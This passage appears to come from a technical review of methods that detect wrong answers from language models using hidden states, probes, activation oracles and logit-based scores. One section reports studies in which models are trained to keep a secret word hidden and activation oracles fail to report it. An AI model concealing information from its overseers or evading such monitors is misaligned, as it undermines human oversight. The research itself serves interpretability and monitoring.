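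The hidden states' position in the text also matters, because some models write a long deliberation before giving their solution. When the four-billion-parameter Qwen3 did this, AUROC was 0.672 when HSRM used the hidden states from the whole text and 0.884 when it used only those from after the deliberation. A hidden state from the middle of the deliberation can reflect a mistake that the model later corrects, so it is a poor guide to the final answer. Leaving out the deliberation hardly changed the accuracy of the chosen solutions, which went from 86.3% to 87.0%.

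### Reading another model's hidden states

A target model's hidden states are less useful if the model is confidently wrong. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, define a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that the model repeats, in meaning, in all 15 further samples. An example would be the target model answering "Leda" every time. As models get larger, their other errors become much rarer, but the number of self-consistent errors stays about the same or rises.

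Methods that look for disagreement between samples can't detect self-consistent errors, because the samples agree. On science questions answered by Llama-3.1-8B, one such method, semantic entropy, had an AUROC of 0.88 for inconsistent errors and 0.46 for self-consistent ones. A probe on the model's own hidden states scored 0.92 and 0.79, so it still did better than chance on self-consistent errors. Its score may be lower for them because a model that has learned a falsehood processes it much as it processes a fact.

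Another model probably hasn't learned the same falsehood. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors, though part of the gap may be because Llama-3.1-70B is five times larger and has learned more facts. Tan and colleagues therefore give the question and the target model's answer to a second model as text. The second model processes this text without generating any, and a probe reads its hidden state at the last token. If the second model associates Hermione with Helen, its hidden state after "Leda" may differ from its state after a correct answer.

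The method combines this probe's score $s_V$ with the score $s_M$ from a probe on the target model's own hidden states:

$$s = (1 - \lambda)\, s_M + \lambda\, s_V .$$

If the target model's probe gives "Leda" a score of 0.30 for being wrong and the second model's probe gives it 0.80, equal weighting gives a combined score of 0.55. A validation set determines the weight $\lambda$. For Llama-3.1-8B, adding the second probe raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors in science questions from 0.79 to 0.87. With probes trained on trivia instead, it rose from 0.73 to 0.83.

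Comparing different second models shows where the improvement comes from. The target model in this comparison is Qwen2.5-7B, whose own probe reached 0.825 on self-consistent errors.

| Second model | Weight $\lambda$ | Its probe alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.25 | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.50 | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.85 | 0.874 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.00 | 0.869 | 0.869 |

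The small model from another family adds more than the other small model, which fits the idea that related models share mistakes. With the large models, the target model's hidden states contribute almost nothing, and for Qwen2.5-72B they have zero weight. In that case the method is a text verifier whose verdict is read from its own internal signals, and it doesn't need those of the model that wrote the answer.

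A verifier can also use a second model without reading its hidden states. In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) sample answers from both models and measure how well they agree. To save money, they consult the second model only when the target model's own samples agree moderately. When those samples agree closely, the system accepts the answer without consulting the second model. It would therefore miss a self-consistent error such as a repeated "Leda", which is where a second model is most useful. The cross-model probe runs the second model on every answer, but needs only a single pass over the text and no sampling.

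### Linking an answer to a self-judgment

A target model can also judge its own answer, as in P(True). *Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (Mi, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) treats that judgment as a second answer, which may also be wrong. Its method, LaaB, trains two detectors. One uses internal signals from when the model writes the answer to estimate whether the answer is wrong. The other does the same for the judgment.

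The two estimates are logically linked. If the target model outputs "Yes, Leda is correct", the answer is wrong exactly when the judgment is wrong, and if it outputs "No", the answer is wrong exactly when the judgment is right. Suppose the second detector gives the judgment a 0.7 probability of being wrong. The probability that "Leda" is wrong is then 0.7 after a "Yes" and 0.3 after a "No". The same rule converts each answer's label into a training label for the judgment, so LaaB needs labels only for the answers.

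During training, LaaB penalises the gap between this implied probability and the first detector's own estimate. The penalty on each detector is larger when the other gives more probability to the true label, which limits the harm a weak detector can do to a strong one. After training, LaaB discards the second detector, so the target model no longer has to judge its answers and checking them takes no more compute than with an ordinary probe.

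The gains are small but fairly consistent. Mi and colleagues applied LaaB to detectors based on hidden states, token probabilities and attention, for four target models. They measured macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and then averages the results for the two classes. Averaged over four benchmarks, macro F1 rose in all 12 combinations of detector and model, by between 0.04 and 1.9 points. For the hidden-state detector on Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 73.9 to 75.2. Keeping both detectors at inference added at most about one more point for that detector and nearly doubled the computation needed to run the language model.

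LaaB helped more on unfamiliar data. It raised macro F1 by 2.6 to 4.3 points when the same detector was trained on three benchmarks and tested on the fourth. Mi and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages the detector from relying on patterns peculiar to one benchmark, because such patterns are unlikely to appear in both the answer and the judgment. However, both sets of signals come from the same model. If the model has firmly learned that Leda was Hermione's mother, it will probably also confidently judge that answer correct, and LaaB uses no outside knowledge that could contradict it.

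### Sending signals as numbers or text

Token probabilities are the easiest internal signals to obtain, because a provider can return them without exposing hidden states. *HALT* (2026) uses the log-probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each position. It adds five summary measures, such as how evenly the probability is spread and where the chosen token ranks, and treats the resulting 25 numbers per token as a time series. At the name "Leda", the series would include the log-probability of "Helen" if "Helen" was among the 20.

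A developer could also write such probabilities into a verifier's prompt as digits. This would work with any language model and require no trained encoder, but published verifiers that do it are hard to find. *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening* (2026) describes a similar method that uses the model's stated confidence instead of a quantity read from inside it. A language model decides whether a paper belongs in a literature review and rates its confidence as high, medium or low. If the rating is below high, or the reasoning contains words such as "unclear", the system repeats the question with the earlier rating included in the prompt.

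Writing a signal into the prompt also carries a risk that the verifier will change its verdict in response to a low probability, whether or not the number is genuine. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) reports that models respond to uncertainty tags inserted into their text, even though they are poor at noticing their own errors as they work. Giving the verifier shuffled probabilities would be a simple way to test this.

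### Choosing between the designs

Lack of access to a model's internals often rules out a design, however accurate it is. A customer who receives only text can't use an activation oracle, HSRM or LaaB, but can still use the cross-model probe if all the weight goes to the second model.

| Design | Access needed | Labels needed | New questions after training? | Cost | Must the two models share an architecture? |
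|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIVE | Target model's hidden states during denoising | Right or wrong, plus error type | No | Trains and runs a 7B verifier | No, a trained encoder maps between them |
| Activation oracle | Target model's hidden states | Question-answer pairs and classification labels, but none for the target model's own answers | Yes | 10 H100-hours of training for an 8B model, then one run of it per question | Yes, as built here: both start from the same base model |
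| HSRM | Target model's hidden states | Right or wrong for many solutions to each problem | No | 2–3 million parameters, no extra language-model pass | No second language model |
| Cross-model probe | Second model's hidden states, and usually the target model's | Right or wrong | No | One pass through the second model per answer | No, and a different family may help |
| LaaB | Target model's internal signals | Right or wrong | No | Self-judgments during training, then only a small detector | No second language model |

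## Does the verifier use the internal evidence, and how much does it add?

A verifier that receives hidden states may learn to ignore them, or use them only for information it could have gotten from the text. Researchers test this by removing or replacing the hidden states and measuring how far AUROC falls. The drop depends on whether they retrain the verifier after the change, because a verifier trained with hidden states can do badly without them even if they were redundant.

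Zhao and colleagues ran their fullest set of tests on Dream's answers to TriviaQA. They give AUROC as a percentage, so guessing scores 50.

| Verifier | Evidence besides the question and answer | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, untrained | None | 76.39 |
| The selector's probe | Hidden states only, without the text | 84.77 |
| Text-only control | None | 88.54 |
| HIVE | 16 selected units | 92.36 |
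| HIVE, shuffled prefix | A prefix of the same size that no longer matches the answer | 88.57 |
| HIVE, prefix removed at test time | None | 86.64 |
| HIVE, random units | 16 units picked at random | 85.85 |

### What each comparison rules out

HIVE scores 15.97 points higher than the untrained model, but training on text alone accounts for 12.15 of those points. With 48,902 labelled answers to train on, a verifier can learn the grader's standards and the kinds of question Dream tends to get wrong without using hidden states. The untrained model is therefore a poor baseline for measuring how much the internal evidence adds.

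The probe scored 84.77, so the selected hidden states carry information about errors. However, the target model computed those states from the question and the answer, so the probe may be using information that a verifier could also get from the text. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) shows this overlap in a task where an answer's label depends on whether an identifier exists in a fixed knowledge base. The identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.983 on Qwen's answers. A detector using only hidden states did better on this task than on a multiple-choice one, but adding hidden states to signals from the model's output raised AUROC by only 0.002 for Qwen and 0.004 for Llama, compared with 0.029 and 0.060 on the multiple-choice task.

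The text-only control addresses both problems. It shares HIVE's correctness labels, data splits, training schedule and scoring method. HIVE's AUROC is 3.82 points higher. AUROC is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer that a verifier ranks correctly, so the control misorders about 11.5% of pairs and HIVE about 7.6%.

HIVE also has 16 extra input positions and a trained encoder, which might improve its score regardless of what the vectors contain. The shuffled prefix tests this by replacing the prefix with one of the same size from a different answer, so the verifier judging "Leda" might receive hidden states from an answer about a football club. AUROC falls to 88.57, almost exactly the score of the text-only control, so the gain depends on internal evidence from the answer being judged.

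Zhao and colleagues don't say whether they retrained the verifier on shuffled prefixes or shuffled them only at test time. Retraining seems more likely, because shuffling only at test time would probably have misled the verifier and pushed its score below the text-only control's. If they did retrain it, it presumably learned to ignore the shuffled prefixes. In either case, extra capacity doesn't explain the gain, because a verifier that benefited merely from having a prefix would do equally well with a shuffled one.

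### Why removal overstates the value of the evidence

Taking the prefix away from the finished verifier costs 5.72 points, 1.90 more than HIVE's lead over the retrained control. Write $A_{\text{full}}$ for HIVE's AUROC, $A_{\text{removed}}$ for its AUROC after removal and $A_{\text{text}}$ for the AUROC of the text-only control. Then

$$A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{removed}} = (A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{text}}) + (A_{\text{text}} - A_{\text{removed}}).$$

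The first bracket measures how much the evidence adds for a developer who could train either verifier. The second measures the penalty for using a verifier on a kind of input that was absent from its training. Part of this penalty probably arises because the verifier learns less from the text when the prefix is present during training. If the prefix already marks "Leda" as doubtful, the loss on that example is low, so training does less to improve the verifier's ability to detect the mistake from the question itself. Without the prefix, the verifier depends on that ability, which never fully developed.

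Suppose the prefix held only an encoded copy of the question and the answer. If a verifier learned to depend on that copy, removing it would lower AUROC even though the copy added no information. A text-only control, retrained without the prefix, would perform as well as the full system, showing that the copy was unnecessary.

The penalty is larger on LLaDA's answers to HotpotQA. Removing the prefix lowers performance by 5.23 points, but HIVE leads the retrained control by only 1.73, so about two-thirds of the loss comes from the verifier's dependence on its usual input. The removal test still shows that HIVE's verifier uses the prefix, since a verifier that ignored it would perform just as well without it.

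Results with random units need the same care. For LLaDA on HotpotQA, Zhao and colleagues kept the trained verifier and gave it 16 random units from the same answer. It scored 84.86, below the 85.71 it reached with no prefix and well below the text-only control's 89.21. Random units still hold some evidence about the answer, and a verifier trained on them could at worst learn to ignore them, so the low score mostly reflects how the units differed from those in training. On Dream, random units also scored below the text-only control, which suggests that the verifier wasn't retrained there either. The 6.51-point drop on Dream therefore can't be taken as the value of choosing the right units.

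The same uncertainty applies to the other tests of selection. With Dream on TriviaQA, AUROC was 89.17 when all 16 units came from the final step and 88.34 when an equal number came from each step. Nearly all of HIVE's gain depends on learned selection if Zhao and colleagues retrained the verifier for these tests. Otherwise, some of the loss is again due to unfamiliar input, and a retrained verifier might do nearly as well with a simple selection rule.

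The two halves of each unit are easier to assess, because the verifier stayed above the text-only control with either one. Its AUROC was 90.48 with only the last token's states and 89.93 with only the changed tokens' states, gains of 1.94 and 1.39 points over the control. Using both halves added 3.82 points, more than the sum of the separate gains, so each half improves on the text alone and neither makes the other redundant. Removing information about where a unit came from lowered AUROC less, to 90.93 without the step embeddings and 91.43 without the layer embeddings.

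### The gain across settings

HIVE beat the text-only control in all six combinations of target model and benchmark. NQOpenLike is a set of open-ended questions derived from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. The last column gives the reduction in wrongly ordered pairs.

| Target model and benchmark | Text-only control | HIVE | Gain | Fewer misordered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
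| Dream, HotpotQA | 89.42 | 91.76 | 2.34 | 22% |
| Dream, NQOpenLike | 83.61 | 85.74 | 2.13 | 13% |
| Dream, TriviaQA | 88.54 | 92.36 | 3.82 | 33% |
| LLaDA, HotpotQA | 89.21 | 90.94 | 1.73 | 16% |
| LLaDA, NQOpenLike | 81.11 | 85.71 | 4.60 | 24% |
| LLaDA, TriviaQA | 86.40 | 90.66 | 4.26 | 31% |

The gain averages 3.15 points in AUROC and 2.28 points in AUPRC. All six results show a gain, but each comes from a single training run, so the direction is more reliable than the size of any one gain.

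A small probe that needs much less compute came close to the text-only control. It is based on CCS, a method for finding truth-related patterns in hidden states, and it reads the average of the answer's hidden states. It slightly outperformed the control in three of the six settings, including Dream on TriviaQA, where it scored 88.75. The selector's own probe scored about four points lower there, at 84.77, so hidden states without text can do better than that probe does. Zhao and colleagues don't test a simple weighted average of the CCS score and the text-only verifier's score. Testing one would show how much of HIVE's gain requires passing the evidence into the verifier, and how much comes from having two detectors that make different mistakes.

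The internal evidence also helped on benchmarks the verifier had not been trained on. Zhao and colleagues trained both verifiers on Dream's TriviaQA answers and tested them on HotpotQA and NQOpenLike without further training. HIVE scored 85.32 on HotpotQA, against 82.47 for the text-only control, and 80.78 on NQOpenLike, against 75.68. These gains over the control, 2.85 and 5.10 points, are larger than when both verifiers were trained on each benchmark directly. On NQOpenLike, training on TriviaQA instead lowered the control's score by 7.93 points and HIVE's by 4.96, so the patterns in the hidden states seem to have carried over better than those in the text.

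Even so, training on labelled examples from the new benchmark helped more than using hidden states. A text-only verifier trained on HotpotQA scored 89.42 on that benchmark, 4.10 points above the transferred HIVE, and the difference on NQOpenLike was 2.83 points. The test is also fairly mild, since all three benchmarks ask for short factual answers and the hidden states always came from Dream.

### Reconstructed text and second opinions

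An activation oracle can appear to uncover a model's internal state when it has only recovered the nearby words. Bauer and colleagues tried to discourage this shortcut, called text inversion. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* gives the example of a model that writes about modular arithmetic and then changes course. An oracle might report that the model is uncertain about modular arithmetic, but it could have recovered the topic from the preceding words and added the uncertainty as a plausible guess. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* adds that the oracle is itself a capable language model and can sometimes answer from its own knowledge.

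The remedy is again a text-only comparison. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) gave the reading model the target model's original input in place of its hidden states. On some tasks, descriptions based on hidden states provided no information beyond what the reading model could get from that input.

This objection applies less to HIVE, because its text-only control already receives the full question and answer, so reconstructing them from the hidden states would give HIVE no advantage. But the control doesn't show whether the gain comes from the target model's own uncertainty or from factual information that a second model provides. Dream's hidden states might help with "Leda" because Dream was uncertain about the name, or because they encode some knowledge of Greek myth that the Qwen verifier lacks.

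*Masked by Consensus* (2026) distinguishes public information from privileged knowledge in probes that predict whether a model will answer correctly. Public information consists of features of the question, such as its subject, that any model reading it could represent. Privileged knowledge is specific to one model, such as whether it succeeded in recalling a fact. A researcher could separate the two in HIVE by giving the verifier hidden states from an unrelated model that had read the same question and answer. If HIVE kept its lead with those states, the denoising steps would not be the source of the gain.

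Using a second model may itself help. In experiments by Tan and colleagues, a large second model's hidden states made the target model's own almost unnecessary. HIVE's average gain is also slightly larger for LLaDA (3.53 points) than for Dream (2.76), which started from Qwen2.5 weights and so probably shares more knowledge with the verifier. But the smallest of the six gains is also LLaDA's, on HotpotQA, so this pattern is weak support at best.

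### When the model's own judgment gives no help

Hidden states' contribution can also be measured by comparing only cases that a verifier without them scores alike. Wang and Lai (2026) did this in *CLOSE* for vision-language models, which sometimes describe objects that aren't in an image, such as a handbag on a restaurant floor. For every object in a caption, they showed the same model the image again without the caption and asked, for example, "Is there a handbag in this image?" The probability of "yes", P(yes), separated invented objects from real ones with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.95, but the model still answered "yes" for 38% to 56% of the objects it had invented.

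Wang and Lai then added a linear classifier, the scorer, which reads the hidden state at the first token of the object's name in a middle layer. They trained it without human labels, using provisional labels based on four measurements. These included how much the hidden state changed when a plain grey image replaced the real one, and how unusual the state was compared with those for other objects. They labelled the most suspicious 12.5% of mentions as invented and the least suspicious half as real. They trained the scorer on these labels, then used it to help revise them over ten rounds. To combine the scorer with P(yes), they converted both scores to ranks and weighted P(yes) at 0.7 and the scorer at 0.3.

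For LLaVA-1.5-7B, Wang and Lai sorted the objects into bins with similar P(yes). Within a bin, P(yes) was of little further use, with AUROCs from 0.50 to 0.77. Adding the hidden states raised these to between 0.65 and 0.86. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the range rose from 0.49–0.87 to 0.60–0.90. The scorer's mistakes also differed from the model's. Among objects that the model affirmed, the scorer placed 68% to 82% of the invented ones in the riskiest 35% of mentions, but only 17% to 29% of the real ones, across four models and two image collections.

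Overall AUROC rose much less, by 0.008 to 0.023 on the test images for these two models, because most pairs of an invented and a real object fall in different bins, where P(yes) already orders them correctly. If 15% of pairs shared a bin and AUROC among them rose from 0.65 to 0.75, overall AUROC would rise by 0.015. The improvement was still useful in practice. When the system rejected about a fifth of LLaVA's object mentions in 500 test images, adding the scorer removed 27 more invented objects and kept 26 more real ones than P(yes) alone.

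Two things weaken the within-bin results as evidence about internal states. First, the results come from the development images, whose labels Wang and Lai used to choose which layers to read. Second, the scorer may rely partly on an object's position in the caption. Between 3% and 8% of objects in the first third of a caption were invented, compared with 21% to 41% in the last third. A hidden state can reflect this position, but P(yes) can't because the repeated question omits the caption. In LLaVA, one of the four measurements behind the provisional labels distinguished invented objects almost entirely through their position. A word count would give the position without any access to the model, so the fairest baseline would combine P(yes) with position.

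### Evidence that a reader fails to report

Training an activation oracle on a model's hidden states can also make it worse at finding a word the model is keeping secret. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-8B to play a guessing game in which each copy gave clues to one secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without saying it. They then trained a separate oracle on the hidden states of each copy.

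The oracles did worse when they were trained on a model with a secret word instead of the original Qwen3-8B. For models trained only on the game and willing to give clues, an oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B named the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for those trained on a model with the same secret. All the oracles did worse on models trained to refuse questions about the word, and the differences between them were smaller.

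The failure depends on which word the oracle saw in training. Bersia and Gaintseva also trained a model with two secrets, "leaf" and "moon". When that model gave clues, the "leaf" oracle assigned a probability of 0.011 to "leaf" and 0.239 to "moon", while the "moon" oracle assigned 0.069 to "leaf" and 0.143 to "moon". This may be because a trace present in every training example can't help the oracle tell one correct answer from another, so the oracle learns to ignore it.

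The "leaf" oracle seems to have retained information about the secret word internally. In 93.0% of cases, a linear probe on one of its late layers correctly identified which of the five secrets the target model held, compared with 94.3% for the original oracle. However, the probe was trained and tested on the same target models, so it may have identified the model rather than the word. An intervention gives stronger evidence, because removing the oracle's training updates from layers 18 to 23 made the secret word between 1.5 and 3 times as probable. This would be hard to explain if the oracle had never encoded the word. The oracles often gave a wrong word with high confidence, so low confidence was not a reliable sign of their errors.

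Unlike these oracles, which were never rewarded in training for naming the secret, HIVE is trained on labels for what it has to report, whether each answer is wrong. It is therefore less likely to have the same kind of blind spot, though it could still miss a type of error that was rarely labeled in its training data. The oracle results also show that a small gain over a text-only control doesn't prove that the hidden states contain little additional evidence, because they may contain evidence that the verifier never learned to use.

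## How is a verdict read as a continuous score, and when does the reading fail?

The AUROCs of HIVE and its text-only control depend on how a verdict is converted to a score. Both calculate the score from the logits of two digits. Other verifiers average over a rating scale, count repeated verdicts or generate the score as text. The choice of method can matter far more than the three points of AUROC that hidden states add, because the same model can look useless under one method and fairly reliable under another.

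### The decision-logit score

Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by $e^{z_0}$ gives a simpler form of the score for "wrong":

$$s = \frac{e^{z_0}}{e^{z_0} + e^{z_1}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_0 - z_1)}} = \sigma(z_0 - z_1).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The score depends only on the difference between the logits. The logits of 3.2 and 1.0 for "Leda" differ by 2.2, which gives a score of 0.90, and logits of 13.2 and 11.0 would give the same score. A difference of 0 gives 0.5, 4.6 gives 0.99 and 6.9 gives 0.999. Because the sigmoid always increases, ranking answers by $s$ or by $z_0 - z_1$ produces the same order and therefore the same AUROC.

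The verifier also gives some probability to tokens that aren't verdicts, such as a quotation mark before the digit. Suppose that for "Leda" the digit 0 has a probability of 0.45 and the digit 1 has 0.05, while other tokens share the remaining half. For the right answer, "Helen", the digits have 0.48 and 0.52. Ranking by the raw probability of 0 would make Helen look more likely to be wrong than Leda. Renormalising, or dividing by the total for the two digits, gives 0.90 for Leda and 0.48 for Helen. The decision-logit score does this automatically because it leaves other tokens out of the sum.

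The same step matters for longer scales. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) applies a softmax because the probabilities of the allowed ratings may add up to less than 1. The softmax has to receive logits or log-probabilities. The paper's text describes logits, but its printed formula exponentiates the probabilities themselves, which would flatten them. On a five-point scale, a judge that was certain of a 5 would then get an average rating of 3.5.

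### Tokens that mean the same verdict

A verdict can correspond to several tokens. "Yes", "yes" and "yes" with a leading space usually have separate entries in a model's vocabulary, and a digit may also have separate entries with and without a leading space. The probability of a verdict is the sum of the probabilities of its variants. For two variants with logits $a$ and $b$, the combined logit is $\log(e^a + e^b)$.

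The verdict can change depending on how the logits for different tokenizations of 0 and 1 are combined. Suppose the two variants of 0 ("wrong") have logits of 3.0 and 2.0, and those of 1 have 3.2 and −2.0. Adding the variants' probabilities gives "wrong" a score of 0.53, keeping only the larger logit for each digit gives 0.45, and averaging the logits gives 0.87. Zhao and colleagues don't specify which rule HIVE uses to combine them, so someone rebuilding it would have to choose one.

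The software must also find the position of the verdict in the reply. HIVE's fixed output format makes this easy. Another way is to supply the opening of the reply, such as "Rating:", and read the next token. The position is less obvious in free text, and a reply may contain no usable verdict. The evaluation must then assign that reply a default score, which affects AUROC like any other score.

### Ties from rounding

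HIVE runs its verifier in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with two to three significant digits. Between 16 and 32, this format can represent only multiples of 0.125. If both decision logits fell in that range, their difference could take at most 255 values, so most of the 13,973 test answers from Dream on TriviaQA would have tied scores. Converting the logits to a more precise format afterwards wouldn't restore the lost digits.

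Applying the sigmoid in bfloat16 would create more ties, because every probability above about 0.998 (a logit difference of only 6.2) rounds to 1. Ranking by the logit difference avoids these extra ties, and computing the final logits in 32-bit precision reduces the ties caused by rounding the logits themselves.

If rounding tied 2% of the pairs and the exact scores would have ordered 60% of those correctly, AUROC would fall by 0.2 points, because each tie counts as half a correct ordering. Zhao and colleagues don't report how many scores tie, but an effect of this size would be small compared with HIVE's gain over the text-only control. Rounding matters more when most scores cluster near 0 or 1.

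### Five readings of the same oracles

*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested five ways to obtain a confidence score from an activation oracle. Each oracle read a target model's hidden states and had to name the model's secret word. Combining 20 secret words, 100 prompts for the target model and three wordings of the question to the oracle gave 6,000 samples per method and oracle. Each question had one exact answer, so the results don't depend on a fallible grader.

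AUROC here is the chance that a correct answer from the oracle has a higher confidence score than a mistaken one, so the score corresponds to a verifier's confidence in its own verdict.

| Method | Confidence score | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written number | A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | 0.516 | 0.404 | 0.500 | 0.531 |
| Fixed labels | Probability of "very high" among five confidence labels | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.635 | 0.813 |
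| Answer probability | Product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens | 0.840 | 0.835 | 0.666 | 0.905 |
| Agreement | Share of 20 sampled answers that give the commonest word | 0.829 | 0.851 | 0.724 | 0.887 |
| Candidate scoring | Probability of the best of the 20 possible words | 0.940 | 0.936 | 0.922 | 0.959 |

Candidate scoring forces each of the 20 words in turn as the oracle's answer, adds up the log-probabilities of the word's tokens and applies a softmax to the 20 totals. The word with the highest total becomes the answer. The oracle is correct 53% to 65% of the time with this method, compared with 22% to 43% when it writes freely. The AUROC for candidate scoring is therefore computed on a different set of answers from the others in the table, and only part of its lead comes from better confidence scores.

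Scoring the candidates raised accuracy because nearly all the wrong free-text answers named none of the 20 words. The oracle wrote "secret" or "password", or nothing, and such generic replies took probability away from the right word. When Torrielli and colleagues scored the candidates on those same questions, the right word came first in 32% to 48% of cases.

A verifier always has a list of candidates because its possible verdicts are fixed in advance, unlike an auditor looking for an unknown secret. HIVE's decision-logit score applies candidate scoring to two verdicts. Each is a single digit, so one pass through the verifier provides both logits.

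The fairest comparison in the table is between the written number and the fixed labels, because both rate almost exactly the same answers. For the labels, the researchers asked the oracle to reply with "very low", "low", "medium", "high" or "very high", then calculated the probability of each reply. "Very high" was the most likely label on nearly every sample, so an oracle that wrote out its label would have been no more informative than one that wrote a number. The useful signal was how much probability the other labels received. For example, an oracle would write "very high" whether it gave that label a probability of 0.95 or 0.60.

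Writing a number discards these differences. Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" on essentially every sample, so nearly every pair of answers tied and AUROC was 0.500. Torrielli and colleagues attribute this to chat models being trained in ways that lead them to state high confidence whatever the evidence. But the two methods also differ in their wording and in the replies they allow. Averaging the possible numbers, weighted by the probabilities from their logits, might have recovered some of the same signal.

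Agreement needs neither logits nor a list of candidates, but it takes 20 generations per question and depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the samples are. For Gemma-3-27B, AUROC was 0.887 at a temperature of 1.0 and 0.743 at 0.3, where the samples repeated each other too often.

For a verifier that gives its verdict immediately, sampling at a temperature of 1 only estimates a probability that can be computed directly from the logits. If the probability of a "wrong" verdict is 0.90, the share of "wrong" verdicts among 20 samples has a standard error of 0.07. If the probability is 0.999, a dissenting verdict appears about once in 1,000 samples. Sampling is more useful when the provider returns only text, or when the verifier reasons before it decides.

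### The average rating and the most likely one

Some judges give a rating instead of a yes or no. If $p_k$ is the probability of rating $k$, the expected value is

$$\bar r = \sum_k k\,p_k .$$

Suppose a judge rates answers from 1 to 5. For "Leda", it gives a probability of 0.6 to a rating of 2 and 0.4 to a rating of 1, so the mean is 1.6. For "Helen of Sparta", it gives 0.6 to a rating of 2 and 0.4 to a rating of 4, so the mean is 2.8. The mode, or most likely rating, is 2 for both. If the only ratings are 0 and 1, the mean is the probability of 1, as in the decision-logit score, and the mode is the hard label.

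Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the mean with the mode using four judges, GPT-4o and three open models of seven or eight billion parameters. Each judge had to identify which of two responses people preferred. It rated the responses separately, rated them together or named the better one, in each case with and without writing an explanation first. The five tests were the four parts of the RewardBench benchmark and the whole of MT-Bench. The mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of the 120 resulting comparisons.

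A correct choice earned one point and a tie half a point. When judges rate each response separately, this scoring matches how AUROC counts pairs, except that here both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. The result is therefore direct evidence of how well a verifier's score ranks answers, even though the judges assessed preference and not only correctness.

The mean is more accurate than the mode mainly because it breaks ties. When Llama-3.1-8B rated RewardBench responses separately from 1 to 9 without an explanation, the modes tied in 35% of pairs, and the means chose the right response in 69% of those. With a tie counted as half correct, breaking these ties adds 6.7 percentage points of accuracy, close to the observed difference of 7.1. For GPT-4o, the same calculation gives 3.7 of the observed 4.0 points.

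With a finer rating scale of 1 to 99, ties between GPT-4o's modes rose from 17% to 20% of pairs, presumably because the judge still gave a few familiar numbers most often. The same change of scale cut ties between means rounded to whole numbers from 16% to 3%, so a developer who needs whole-number ratings can use the rounded mean instead of the mode.

These judges date from 2024, but the pattern also appears in later work. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) tested small open judges, including newer models such as Qwen3.5-9B, and found that expected ratings agreed with human scores better than the most likely rating did in most runs. Each of the five rating scales it tried, from 1–3 to 1–100, came first for at least one combination of judge and dataset, so the scale is worth choosing on validation data.

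### Why reasoning first can weaken the score

In experiments by Wang and colleagues, asking a judge to explain itself before rating often made the mean of its ratings less accurate. Judging without an explanation was better in 30 of the 40 comparisons that used the mean. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, in percent, for judges that rated each response separately.

| Judge | Mode, reasoning first | Mode, no reasoning | Mean, reasoning first | Mean, no reasoning |
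|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 84.0 | 87.4 | 88.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 | 72.2 | 72.7 | 79.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4 | 62.7 | 63.8 | 72.1 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3 | 66.0 | 64.6 | 75.2 |

Leaving out the reasoning raised the mean's accuracy by 6.5 points on average and the mode's by only 1.4. This suggests that the judges' choices changed less than the information in their probabilities. The spread of GPT-4o's ratings supports this, with an average standard deviation of 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it, after rescaling the ratings to run from 0 to 1.

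Reasoning narrows the spread because the judge commits itself in the text. Let $r$ stand for one possible piece of reasoning. The overall probability of the verdict "wrong" is

$$P(\text{wrong}) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(\text{wrong} \mid r).$$

Suppose that a verifier's reasoning about "Leda" rejects the answer in 70% of runs, after which the verifier gives "wrong" a probability of 0.99. In the other 30%, the reasoning accepts the answer, and "wrong" gets a probability of 0.01. Averaged over runs, the probability of "wrong" is about 0.70, but any single run returns either 0.99 or 0.01, because the score is read after the reasoning has already reached a conclusion and so leaves out the uncertainty about which conclusion it would reach.

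One way to address this problem is to average the scores from several sampled reasonings. The average over $n$ runs, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i$, where $s_i$ is the score from run $i$, estimates the overall probability. In the example, its standard error is about 0.20 with five runs and 0.10 with 20, so a usable estimate takes many times the computation of a single verdict. Averaging captures only uncertainty that makes the runs differ. If the verifier accepts "Leda" in every run because it has learned the wrong family tree, the average will be as confident as each run.

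An experiment by Wang and colleagues shows why it helps to average a judge's probabilities before taking a verdict, though they didn't test averages over many reasonings. Judges compared two responses in both orders, because a judge may favour whichever comes first. Llama-3.1-8B reasoned before choosing between "better", "worse" and "equal". It was right 56.7% of the time when the researchers took a verdict from each order and combined the two, and 73.1% when they averaged the probabilities before taking a verdict. If one order gives a response a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.4, the two verdicts cancel out, but the average of 0.65 still favours that response.

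Reasoning can still be worthwhile. The smaller judges needed it to pick the better of two responses directly. On MT-Bench, Prometheus-2-7B was right 75.4% of the time with reasoning and 33.4% without. A verifier may likewise need to work through a calculation before it can judge the answer, and a wide spread of probabilities is useless if the verifier can't do the task.

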